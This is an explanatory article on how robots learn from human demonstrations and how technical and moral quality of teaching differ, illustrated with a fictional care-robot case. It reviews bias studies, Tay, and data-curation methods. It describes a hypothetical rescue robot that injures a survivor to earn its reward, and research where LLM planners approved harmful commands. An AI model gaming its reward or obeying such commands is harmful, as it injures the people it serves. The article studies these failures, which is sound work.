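# How robots can tell good human teaching from bad, and what decides what is right to learn

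## How robots learn from people

Robots can learn new skills from people instead of having code written for each one, an approach engineers often call learning from demonstration. A person performs a task, explains it or reacts to the robot's attempts, and a learning algorithm turns the resulting data into behaviour. That person is the teacher, expert or not, and everything they supply is teaching. No manufacturer can program a robot for every kitchen in advance, but the people who live or work in a kitchen can show the robot what they need. The drawback is that the robot's behaviour then depends on what those people happen to show it.

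In a fictional example, three people teach a home-care robot in an older woman's flat. Ana, a carer, skilfully shows it how to bring the evening tablets. Ben, a nephew, demonstrates the same task clumsily, bumping the cabinet door, dropping the box and taking a detour round the table. Cal, a visitor, shows the robot how to open the woman's drawer and take out her cash, moving as smoothly as Ana. Simpler robots of this kind already work in homes. Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one that reminds a couple in New Hampshire about exercise and medication, and the University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026) reports home tests of a robot for people with dementia.

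### The forms of teaching

A teacher can demonstrate a task to a robot in several ways. In the simplest, she does the task with her own hands while a camera records. The video shows what happened to the tablets but contains no motor commands, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper, so her movements must be translated into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes one solution, in which a network first learns a compact code for the movements in plain video and a small decoder then learns to turn that code into robot actions.

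Guiding a robot by hand avoids the need to translate human movements into robot movements. The teacher moves the robot's arm while the motors cancel its weight, and the robot records how its own joints move. In remote driving, or teleoperation, she steers the robot with a joystick, a second robot arm or tracked hand movements, and the robot again records its own motion.

The quality of a recording depends partly on how the person demonstrates the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm three tasks by hand-guiding, joystick and hand gestures, then replayed each recording several times. For picking up a peg, the joystick gave the most reliable replays (99.2% succeeded, against 88.0% for hand-guiding). For touching a measuring point with a probe, hand-guiding succeeded 83.0% of the time, the joystick 80.3% and gestures 72.2%.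 Wrapping a cable went badly with every method, with success between 48.8% and 58.1%, although a hand-guided demonstration took about 24 seconds and the others more than a minute. The sample was small, and the experiment tested replay, not learning. The teachers mostly understood the goal, and the most common failures were in execution, when the grip slipped or the probe missed its mark.

Kim, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* that demonstrations capture the nuances of movement but often leave the logic and intention unclear, whereas language can state a goal but is hard to convert into a continuous path through space. They therefore let 20 people without programming experience talk while demonstrating football tactics in mixed reality. One instruction was to pass if the opponent approaches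 and to shoot if he stays back. A single recording shows only one of those choices, while the instruction gives both and the condition for each. Similarly, if Ana always brings the tablets after supper, the recordings cannot show whether the meal is a condition or a coincidence, but she can explain that in one sentence.

In the remaining forms of teaching, the teacher reacts to something the robot does. A correction, such as a push on the arm or the words "further left", indicates that a particular stretch of behaviour was wrong and roughly how to change it. A rating scores what the robot has just done but doesn't indicate what would have been better. In a comparison, the teacher sees two attempts and chooses the one she prefers. People find this choice easy, but it carries at most one bit of information. Algorithms can use ratings and comparisons to fit a model of what the teacher approves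 of, then train the robot to score well on that model. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 robot-teaching studies. They judged repeated ratings and comparisons to be consistent but limited in what they can express, spoken feedback to be expressive and efficient, and continuous demonstrations to be natural but often ambiguous.

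### States, actions, policies and rewards

The state, written $s$, is the situation in which the robot has to choose. *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) used a state made up of the arm's joint angles, whether the gripper was open, and the position and orientation of each object. Such a state does not record who owns the objects. A robot that works from cameras has only a partial view of the state, called its observation, which typically consists of images, the current instruction and readings from its own joints. An action, written $a$, is a command for the next moment, such as "move the gripper one centimetre left". Many recent systems output a short sequence of future actions at once.

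A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

A reward function, $R(s,a)$, gives a numerical score to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. It defines what the robot should achieve but not how it should move. For the evening round, it might add ten points when the right tablets reach the resident, subtract a little for every second and subtract a lot for a spilled glass. The best policy for a given reward function has the highest expected total, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below one that makes later points count for less.

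### Behaviour cloning

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions, and behaviour cloning is its simplest form. Engineers cut the demonstrations into $N$ pairs of a state and the action that the teacher took in it. They then adjust the network to make those actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute. It also heavily penalises a policy that gives a recorded action a probability near zero.

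Suppose ten of the recorded pairs share a state in which the drawer is open and the gripper hovers over the cash. In eight of them the teacher takes the cash, and in two he pushes the drawer shut. If $p$ is the probability that the policy takes the cash, these pairs contribute $8\log p + 2\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative, $8/p - 2/(1-p)$, to zero gives $p = 0.8$. The best clone under the formula therefore takes the cash eight times in ten, as the teacher did. If Cal is the only person who demonstrated at that drawer, and he took the cash every time, the best value of $p$ is one.

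The objective contains the recorded states, the recorded actions and the policy's probabilities, but no term for whether an action should be copied. Every state-action pair counts equally, whether it came from Ana, Ben or Cal. An engineer can put a weight $w_i$ in front of each logarithm, or delete Cal's recording before training, but has to base that choice on information from outside the formula.

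Large systems use the same principle. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a robot model trained to maximise the log-likelihood of recorded actions, given an observation and an instruction. In practice, the engineers minimise a sum of three losses. Two of them measure, by different methods, how far the network's output is from the recorded action. The third preserves the network's general ability with images and text, and none of the three measures whether the recorded action was good.

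Behaviour cloning also has a well-known technical weakness. A small error takes the robot into a state that no teacher demonstrated, where the next error is likely to be larger. Dallas and colleagues credit DAgger, a 2011 method, with the turn towards interactive teaching. In DAgger, the robot acts and an expert supplies the right action for the states it actually reaches. This fills the gaps in the data, but if the expert is Cal, who teaches the robot to steal, the robot learns to steal more reliably.

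### A policy, a reward function or a norm

A robot can learn a policy, a reward function or a norm from a demonstration. It infers a reward function by finding a goal that would explain the teacher's behaviour. A norm is a standard that marks a behaviour in a context as obligatory, optional or impermissible.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If someone moves the medicine cabinet to another wall, a policy copied from Ana may send the gripper to the old place. A robot that has instead learned her reward function, which favors getting the tablets to the resident by evening, can plan a new route. A reward function adds up gains and penalties, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for opening the drawer. A norm that forbids taking the resident's cash rules that action out, whatever the gain.

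Cal's teaching can corrupt any of the three. The robot might learn from him the movements of the theft, a reward for cash ending up in Cal's hand, or the norm that visitors may take what they want. A robot that learns goals or norms instead of movements generalises better, but it still needs a way to decide which teaching to accept.

### Robots trained on thousands of hours

Much current work starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and words into movements. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data, so that it can use what it already learned about boxes and colours to follow an instruction like "bring the blue box". Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 system. They also report rapid growth in training data, from about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-2's predecessor, RT-1, in 2022 to about 10,000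 hours for the model $\pi_0$ in 2024 and about 20,000 hours of robots operated by remote control for LingBot-VLA in 2026.

Remote driving is still the dominant method, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, but it is slow, costly and tied to the hardware. Xiaomi's engineers therefore collected more than 100,000 hours of data with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, which people can use without a robot. In a second stage, they trained the model on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to adapt it to robot bodies and ordinary commands. The company reports a 75% success rate on four difficult new tasks, with an average of under ten hours of extra data per task, compared with 40% for the rival model $\pi_{0.5}$. Results like these call for some caution, because Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

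With datasets this large, an AI model may look at the teaching instead of a person. Watching 100,000 hours of recordings without a break would take a person more than eleven years. Xiaomi's engineers had another AI model write the captions, which took roughly two weeks. Each caption describes how the gripper and the objects moved during a short clip, so a correct caption for Cal's demonstration would describe banknotes leaving a drawer, but not whether a robot should learn to take them.

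Some newer systems do grade their data. Kadam and Parsa describe models that learn from failed attempts as well as good ones, because developers give the network a rating of each episode or action during training. One method estimates how much better than expected each action turned out and trains the policy with that estimate as an extra input. On its hardest test tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. With such grading, Ben's fumbling can stay in the data, marked as fumbling. But the grade measures progress on a task, not whether the task is right to learn, so Cal would still score well for emptying a drawer.

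### Lay people as teachers

Someone still has to teach a robot the habits of a particular household, no matter how large its general model is, and that person is unlikely to be an engineer. Non-experts often misjudge what the robot has learned. Dallas and colleagues found studies in which the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its gaze and scripted responses led people to believe it was learning. These people exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it.

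Giving teachers better feedback makes a large difference to how well a robot learns, at least in the laboratory. In *Teaching the Teacher*, 48 people (average age 26) guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to set a table and mix potting soil. All of them could watch the real arm replay what it had learned. Some also had a headset that projected the robot's planned movements into the room, some had a language model's comments on their plans and demonstrations, and some had both. Task completion averaged 0.193 with replay alone, 0.319 with the headset, 0.313 with the comments and 0.556 with both. People with both aids also spent longer teaching than those with replay alone. Comments on how to break a task into skills helped, but comments on individual demonstrations did not.

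*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up by the same research group. The group plans to recruit people who care for older adults, including doctors, nurses and therapists, as well as relatives, friends and neighbours who see the older person at least monthly. None will have a background in robotics or computer science. They will guide a pair of robot arms by hand in the Aware Home, a realistic house at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with automated guidance instead of live help from a robotics expert.

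The full programme has three visits. On the first, participants try to divide household tasks into skills and then watch videos of an expert's solution. On the second, they teach further tasks with the replay, the headset and the language-model comments available. On the third, they invent tasks of their own. A comparison group skips the first visit, to test whether the initial training helps. The researchers will compare how much of each task the robot completes, how accurately participants predict its performance, and how they rate usability, trust and workload.

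The paper is a study plan with no findings or participant numbers, so this group's best evidence on lay teachers is still the laboratory experiment with 48 mostly young adults. The planned measures are sensible for finding out whether carers can get a robot to do what they have in mind. But they would not distinguish a participant who teaches the robot the tablet round on the third visit from one who teaches it to empty a drawer.

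## What makes teaching bad

Bad teaching covers at least seven different faults, and a robot would need different information to notice each of them.

- Teaching is unskilled if the teacher performs the task badly, as Ben does.
- It is factually mistaken if it rests on a false belief about the world. Suppose Ana confuses two similar boxes and carefully shows the robot how to bring the wrong tablets.
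- It is incomplete if it leaves out a limit that the teacher takes for granted and the robot does not know. "Bring the tablets as fast as you can" omits that the robot must not knock the resident over on the way.
- It is prejudiced if it treats people worse because of a group they belong to, without a reason that bears on the task. A carer might teach the robot to follow foreign visitors round the flat and leave the others alone.
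- It is sincere but harmful if the teacher means well and the lesson still wrongs someone. A daughter afraid of falls might teach the robot to lock her mother in. She may have every fact right and still give too little weight to her mother's freedom.
- It is malicious if the teacher knows that the lesson wrongs someone and teaches it anyway, as Cal does.
- It is outside the teacher's authority if the matter is not hers to decide, even when the lesson is sensible. A neighbour who teaches the robot to let delivery drivers in may be right that it would be convenient, but it isn't her door.

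One lesson can have several of these faults. Cal is malicious and has no authority over the resident's money. Some faults also look the same from outside. If a frightened daughter and an abusive one both taught the robot to lock the door, they would leave identical recordings. Knowing each daughter's motive helps to predict what she will teach next, but the resident is locked in either way.

Matthias Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, discusses several of these faults in face-to-face teaching of machines, which is mostly spoken. He calls human instructors "sloppy" because they use vague terms, leave gaps and refer to the wrong objects, errors that another person usually corrects without noticing. He also warns of instructors who don't know the conditions in which the machine will work, and of those with a malicious agenda. Malicious people can also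 harm a robot's learning without teaching it directly, by deliberately corrupting the data that engineers train it on.

A robot's prejudice often can't be traced to a particular teacher. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, notes that training data come from a biased world and carry its biases into the models. People may miss these biases because they tend to think such models are more objective than humans.

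### Technical and moral quality

The technical quality of a demonstration is how well it performs the task it shows. Its moral quality is whether anyone ought to do that task at all. The two can vary independently:

| | The task ought to be done | The task ought not to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Performed well | Ana brings the evening tablets | Cal takes the resident's cash |
| Performed badly | Ben brings the tablets, dropping the box on the way | A clumsier thief jams the drawer and drops the notes |

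In the left column, the resident benefits when the robot learns better. A robot that overcomes Ben's clumsiness brings her the tablets sooner and breaks less. Better learning makes things worse in the right column. A robot that copies the clumsy thief will probably fail to get the money out, so he is a safer teacher than Cal. Engineers who keep only skilful demonstrations would discard Ben's and keep Cal's.

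The table simplifies some cases. If Ben fumbles and a glass falls on the resident's foot, his lack of skill becomes a moral matter. Even technical quality depends on how someone describes the task. When Ana brings the wrong tablets, she succeeds if the task is "bring the box on the left" and fails if it is "bring the evening dose".

### Why skill and consistency do not expose Cal

Suppose the resident asks Ana to take cash from the drawer and pay the hairdresser. Ana opens the drawer, picks up the notes and closes it, with exactly the movements Cal used. The robot's recordings do not show who owns the money or who gave permission.

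Any measure of skill is a function $q$ that gives a recording a score, perhaps for smoothness, speed or reaching the goal. Ana's recording $\tau_A$ and Cal's recording $\tau_C$ are the same, so $q(\tau_A) = q(\tau_C)$ for every possible $q$. A measure of consistency, which compares several recordings, also cannot tell Ana from Cal. If they each repeat their movements five times, they are equally consistent, and both are more consistent than Ben.

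Engineers could make the two recordings differ by adding the missing facts, such as a label marking the cash as the resident's and a note of whether she agreed. But to reject Cal's lesson based on that difference, a robot would also need a rule that taking someone's money without consent is wrong, and that rule is a norm, not a measure of skill. Scheutz similarly argues that learning from data usually cannot yield the normative context of a task because the data set does not contain it.

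A reasonable objection to this argument is that most people are not thieves, so Cal's behaviour should stand out as an outlier if a robot learns from enough people. This works in some conditions. For example, if 98 of 100 teachers push the cash drawer shut and two take the money, a simple comparison picks out the two.

Honest people, however, seldom have a reason to demonstrate anything at a stranger's cash drawer. Suppose only the two thieves and one carer, who pushes the drawer shut, do so out of the 100 teachers. The carer is then the outlier at the drawer, and a policy cloned from these recordings takes the cash two times in three, although only 2% of all the teachers are thieves.

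Rare behaviour can also be right. For example, a single carer might show the robot how to stop the tablet round because the resident has already had her dose, and a robot that discards unusual lessons would discard this one. Common behaviour can also be wrong. If most teachers share a prejudice, the fair-minded teacher is the one who looks unusual in the data. Counting teachers therefore helps against wrongdoing only where many people have taught in the same situation and most of them behaved well, and counting them cannot establish whether they behaved well.

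### What teachers leave unsaid

Incomplete teaching is probably the hardest fault for a well-meaning teacher to notice, because the missing part seems too obvious to mention. Scheutz gives three hypothetical examples.

Suppose someone tells a robot to build a fence. The robot has to get the materials legally, and must not take planks from the neighbour's fence. Or suppose someone asks for a Thanksgiving turkey dinner, and the turkey should be dead before the robot starts cooking. Both instructions would be good if given to a person. The teachers rely on what a "reasonable person" would do, which the robot may not know. They are neither malicious nor mistaken about the facts. In the fence example, the unstated limit protects a neighbour who takes no part in the lesson, so the teacher may not be there when the neighbour discovers the damage.

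The third example is a robot that searches collapsed buildings and is rewarded for reporting wounded people. When it finds someone trapped but unhurt, it cannot report her, so it injures her to collect the reward.

A simple calculation shows why a planner might do this. Suppose the robot earns one point for each wounded person it reports and nothing for anyone else. Leaving the unhurt woman alone is worth 0, while injuring her and reporting her one step later is worth $\gamma$, the discount factor, which is just below one. With a penalty of $c$ points for injuring someone, the plan is worth $\gamma - c$, and the robot still chooses it whenever $c$ is smaller than $\gamma$. A penalty above $\gamma$ would prevent the injury, but someone would have to think of it beforehand and set it that high.

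The teaching in the rescue case is also incomplete, but it has two gaps, while the fence and turkey cases have one each. The teacher didn't forbid the robot to hurt people, and she stated the goal too narrowly, saying "wounded people" when she wanted the robot to find anyone trapped. If she corrects the goal, the robot no longer gains anything by injuring the woman. But it might still push rubble onto one survivor to reach another faster, so she would also need to forbid it to hurt people. Scheutz thinks such cases are hard to prevent without explicit constraints on what the machine may do to reach its goals.

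He sees an advantage for spoken teaching here. A teacher who can talk to the robot can say when, where and within what limits a task is appropriate, which recordings seldom convey. But this depends on the instructor, who may not know how to explain the limits or may not care to. Even a conscientious instructor could not list everything a fence builder must not do.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. Though not a robot with a body, Tay is a well-known example of a machine that learned bad behaviour from the people it talked to. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes it as an imitation of a good-natured young American woman, aimed at people aged 18 to 24. Within hours it was repeating users' racially and politically charged remarks, and it then generated its own. Microsoft had used stress tests and filters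 before the launch. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft's head of research apologised two days after the launch for the "offensive and hurtful tweets".

Repeating what users say requires no learning, so the remarks that Tay generated itself are more worrying. At least some users were presumably provoking it on purpose, which would make this malicious teaching. Tay's case is also a reason not to rely on malicious teachers being rare. Microsoft had a successful chatbot in China with 40 million users, and most people who talk to chatbots probably mean no harm, but anyone who wanted to misuse Tay could seek it out.

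### Stereotypes in a robot arm

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested whether a robot can pick up prejudice that no one meant to teach it. They examined CLIPort, a published imitation-learning method for moving objects on a table. CLIPort uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned internet pictures to judge how well an image matches a phrase. CLIPort's developers trained the robot's movements on tabletop tasks and left CLIP unchanged.

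In each simulated trial, two blocks lay in front of a robot arm, each covered with a passport-style photo. The photos came from a set of 597 people who had classified their own race and sex. The robot received one of 62 commands of the form "pack the doctor block in the brown box", with other words in place of "doctor", and could make up to three moves. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials and logged which faces ended up in the box.

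Across all commands, the robot packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. Of the 28 pairs of race-and-sex groups, 27 differed significantly, by up to 11.7 percentage points. Hundt and colleagues also compared the robot's choices for specific words with its choices for the neutral "person block", after adjusting for how often it packed white men. It chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It was more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker", and less likely to choose women of any group for "doctor".

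A photograph cannot show who is a criminal or a doctor, so Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should have refused. It left both blocks alone in only 33% of trials. They observe that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. The 33% may overstate how often the robot refused, since it could also have stayed still after finding no match.

The researchers count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. With 1.3 million trials, even tiny gaps can pass that test, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the number of significant pairs. The study also covered only one method, and its racial categories were American. Still, it is strong evidence that a robot can pick up prejudice from web pages and act on it. The robot probably learned it from the many people who had captioned pictures online without robots in mind. The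 demonstrations of packing blocks were not the source, so removing the bad ones would not have helped.

More recent work on the underlying networks suggests that the problem has persisted since CLIPort. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat (2025) used a network of the same general type to compare 220 photographs of faces with 150 statements about jobs and activities. They reported gender-linked associations but did not test a robot.

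### Tests with language models

Many newer robots use a large language model to plan, and researchers have tested these models for similar faults. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave two of these models unfinished sentences like those a robot might use to choose an action. In one, a factory robot has to rate its trust in a co-worker, described as, for example, blind or German, as low, medium or high. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

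GPT-3.5 rarely gave harmful answers, but it gave them with high confidence. It assigned low trust to people described as "mute" or "gypsy" with a probability above 0.7. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as high security risks with a probability of at least 0.7. The model predicted a dirty room for "gypsy" but not for "Romani", although both words refer to the same people and many of them consider the first a slur. It had evidently learned how people use the word. GPT-3.5 also gave low rescue priority to people described as white or able-bodied, so not every bias was against disadvantaged groups.

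The researchers deliberately put these personal details into the sentences. A robot that never learns someone's religion cannot act on it in this way, but robots can pick up such details from conversation or cameras. The same project tested harmful instructions, and the models accepted some, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. The journal version appeared in 2025, and Lindahl (2025) reported for Carnegie Mellon University that every tested model had approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

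In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a navigation task: deliver a confidential document about leave to one of two equally distant offices, belonging to "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American". Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the robot to Mary, who therefore got all the extra work. Because Tom and Mary differ in age, sex and background, it is unclear from this experiment which of these mattered.

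Liu and colleagues measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two people's expected workloads. Equal shares give 0, and a split of 90% to 10% gives $\log 9$, or about 2.2. When they randomly altered the personal details before giving them to the model, the split became more even. They warn that this can backfire when a task requires such information. For example, a robot meant to help wheelchair users before others has to know who uses a wheelchair.

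The largest of these tests concerns whom a robot should help first. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses nine scenarios in which a robot can help only one side, contrasting many people with few, young with old, and high status with low. In one, a chief executive and a homeless patient need the same rehabilitation session. The researchers put the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, with four styles of prompt. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions, and used no physical robot.

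They compared the answers with national differences in the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The models matched these differences nearly twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Changing the prompt did not reliably help, although examples that contrasted cultures gave the most consistent gains. All the models in these tests are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

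The survey records what people prefer, and Ng and Kasneci are careful not to treat those preferences as a standard of what is right. In all the countries ranked, people on balance preferred to spare those of higher status, though by different margins. A robot that matched its country's answers perfectly could therefore learn to put a chief executive ahead of a homeless patient.

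## Judging the quality of a demonstration

Most methods for screening robot teaching judge its technical quality. Engineers can use these judgements to discard poor demonstrations, give them less weight in training, or rank demonstrations so that the robot can learn from the ranking. This helps with Ben's clumsiness, but it can also increase Cal's influence.

Suppose the home-care robot has 50 demonstrations, 30 from Ana, 10 from Ben and 10 from Cal. An engineer scores them for skill and discards the lowest fifth, which removes all ten of Ben's. Cal's share rises from 20% to 25% of the remaining 40, although he has added no demonstrations. If the engineer instead keeps Ben's demonstrations but halves their weight, Cal's share of the total weight still rises, to 10/45, or about 22%.

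### Failures, rankings and expertise

Behaviour cloning copies a failed attempt as faithfully as a good one. In the early 2010s, roboticists instead treated failures as examples of what not to do. Their robot compared several failed attempts at the same task. It stayed close to what the attempts had in common, since the person probably had those parts right. Where the attempts differed, it tried nearby movements but avoided the exact ones that had failed. If Ben drops the tablet box five times, always reaching for it the same way but gripping it at different heights, the robot would keep the reach and try other heights. This method suits movements with few adjustable parts. With many joints, there are too many ways to differ from a failure, and the robot probably needs more help from the teacher.

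T-REX, a method from 2019, learns from a ranking and can produce a robot that outperforms its teacher. First, someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A network then learns a reward function whose totals agree with the ranking. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of demonstration $\tau$, the probability that a person ranks $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

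This is a form of the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Suppose Ben's tablet rounds took 60, 50 and 40 seconds, and the person ranked the faster ones higher. A reward of −0.1 per second gives the slowest round −6 and the fastest −4, so the formula predicts that a person would prefer the fastest round to the slowest with probability 0.88. Finally, the robot searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest total reward, which might be a 30-second round, faster than any of Ben's.

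On simulated robots and Atari video games, T-REX often outscored the best demonstration in its data. But going beyond the demonstrations is risky, because three slow rounds don't show how fast the robot can move without endangering the resident.

D-REX, from the same research group, doesn't need a human ranking. Engineers train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, add increasing random movement to it, and assume that the noisier runs are worse. That assumption is reasonable if the policy performs the intended task better than chance. But noise would also disrupt a theft, so if D-REX started from Cal's demonstrations, it would rank the least noisy thefts highest and learn a reward for taking cash.

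ILEED, a 2022 method, estimates how skilled each demonstrator is while it trains the policy. In a simple version, demonstrator $i$ has an expertise $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in state $s$, and chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. An expert follows the good policy $\pi_\theta$, and someone with no expertise picks at random. With four possible actions, one of them clearly best, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 chooses the best one 92.5% of the time, and a demonstrator with 0.2 chooses it 40% of the time. Training adjusts the policy and all the expertise values together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. It can then explain many of Ben's odd movements as chance, so they affect the policy less.

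Because expertise depends on the state, Ben can count as good at opening the cabinet and bad at carrying the box. Cal is the only person who demonstrates at the cash drawer, and he does the same thing every time, so the best fit treats him as an expert there.

### Keeping predictable demonstrations

More data does not always make a better robot. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DROID, a set of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. The developers of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because the data hurt performance.

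Hejna and colleagues' own method, DemInf, needs neither human ratings nor trial runs. It scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states and actions:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(A)$ is high if the actions in the data vary widely, and $H(A \mid S)$ is low if the state makes the action easy to predict. Suppose the cabinet is open half the time. Ana always reaches in when it is open and pulls the door when it is shut, so her demonstrations give $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If Ben chose between the same two actions at random, his demonstrations would give $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

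Real recordings contain images and many joint readings, so DemInf first compresses each state and each short run of actions into a few numbers. It then measures the distance from each state-action pair to the $k$-th most similar pair. It counts how many other states ($n_s$) and how many other actions ($n_a$) lie within that distance, and gives the pair a score of $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, where $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. If people did quite different things in similar states, the distance is large, many states fall within it, and the score is low.

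A demonstration's score is the average of the scores of all its moments. Grasps can score low because the exact time to close a gripper is hard to predict, so engineers who deleted the low-scoring moments would lose grasps.

Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on demonstrations that resemble Ben's. They used a Franka robot arm to collect 60 demonstrations of putting a pen in a cup and 80 of a dish-rack task. In half of each set, the operator deliberately dropped things, took detours or moved jerkily. On the dish-rack task, DemInf separated good from bad as well as the human labels did. In RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 100 demonstrations per task from each of three operators, filtering improved a can-moving policy by over 10% compared with training on everything. On the pen task, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the filtered half, perhaps because a harder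 task needs more examples, or perhaps by chance, since each policy had only 15 trials.

Predictable behaviour is not always useful. A robot that stands still is very predictable, so pauses raise the score, and Hejna and colleagues recommend removing them before scoring. They also assume that every demonstration completes its task, and Cal's thefts do.

### Learning from the robot's own trial runs

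A movement can work for a person and still be a poor model for a robot. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which may slip out when a robot tries to imitate it. Such weaknesses are hard to see in the demonstration itself, so their method, Demo-SCORE, lets the robot try first:

1. Engineers train a policy on all the demonstrations.
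2. They run it at several stages of its training and label each run a success or a failure. Ten runs per stage can be enough.
3. They train small networks to predict from the robot's joint readings whether a run will succeed, and keep the one that best predicts the runs from the last stage.
4. They apply this network to every moment of each original demonstration, and discard demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is below a threshold.
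5. They train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the average prediction over the trial runs used to train the chosen network. In simulation and on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms, the new policies succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all the demonstrations. They failed about half as often as policies from earlier methods that learn from trial runs. The only extra human work is labeling the trial runs as successes or failures, which makes Demo-SCORE practical for large data sets.

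### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

The most direct way to judge one demonstration is to train the robot without it and see whether it does better. For 50 demonstrations, that means training 50 more policies. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer without retraining. They train one policy, let it make some trial runs and score each run $\tau$ with $R(\tau)=1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ on performance is then

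$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the probability of the robot's own action $a'$ would rise if the demonstrated action $a$ were given more weight in training. CUPID calculates $\Psi_a$ from the directions in which the two actions push the network's parameters, corrected for the curvature of the training loss.

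Suppose the robot makes three runs, of which one succeeds and two fail. For one of Ben's demonstrations, the double sum divided by $T$ is 0.1 for the success and 0.2 and 0.3 for the failures. The demonstration's influence is $(0.1-0.2-0.3)/3$, or about −0.13. It contributed more to the failures than to the success, so it is a candidate for removal.

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three tasks with a Franka FR3 arm, using 120 to 160 demonstrations per task and 25 trial runs. CUPID improved performance at tying a rope round a cleat in a figure of eight by 38% on average. The second task was to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin into position, and the rest involved lifting it. The researchers then secretly changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked reliably, and the original policy failed every time.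 After CUPID rebalanced the data towards lifting, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

In the third task, pulling a book from a shelf, success rose from 11 of 25 runs to 21. The original policy had learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even with another book stacked on top, because white backgrounds and horizontal pulls had often occurred together in the demonstrations.

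The rival methods had problems with the last two tasks. DemInf rated demonstrations of sliding the bin more highly because they varied less. Demo-SCORE could not be used on the bin task because it needs both successes and failures to compare. On the bookshelf task, it appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book instead of the white background. Agia and colleagues designed these tasks to show such problems, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap between the methods.

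RoboMimic labels its operators by skill. In simulation, a version of CUPID that also penalises erratic demonstrations beat selection by those labels in three of five comparisons. Selecting data by even a perfect estimate of each teacher's skill may therefore not give the best training set, which would be a problem for methods such as ILEED that rely on the skill of the demonstrator. How much data to discard also depends on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at placing a nut on a peg.

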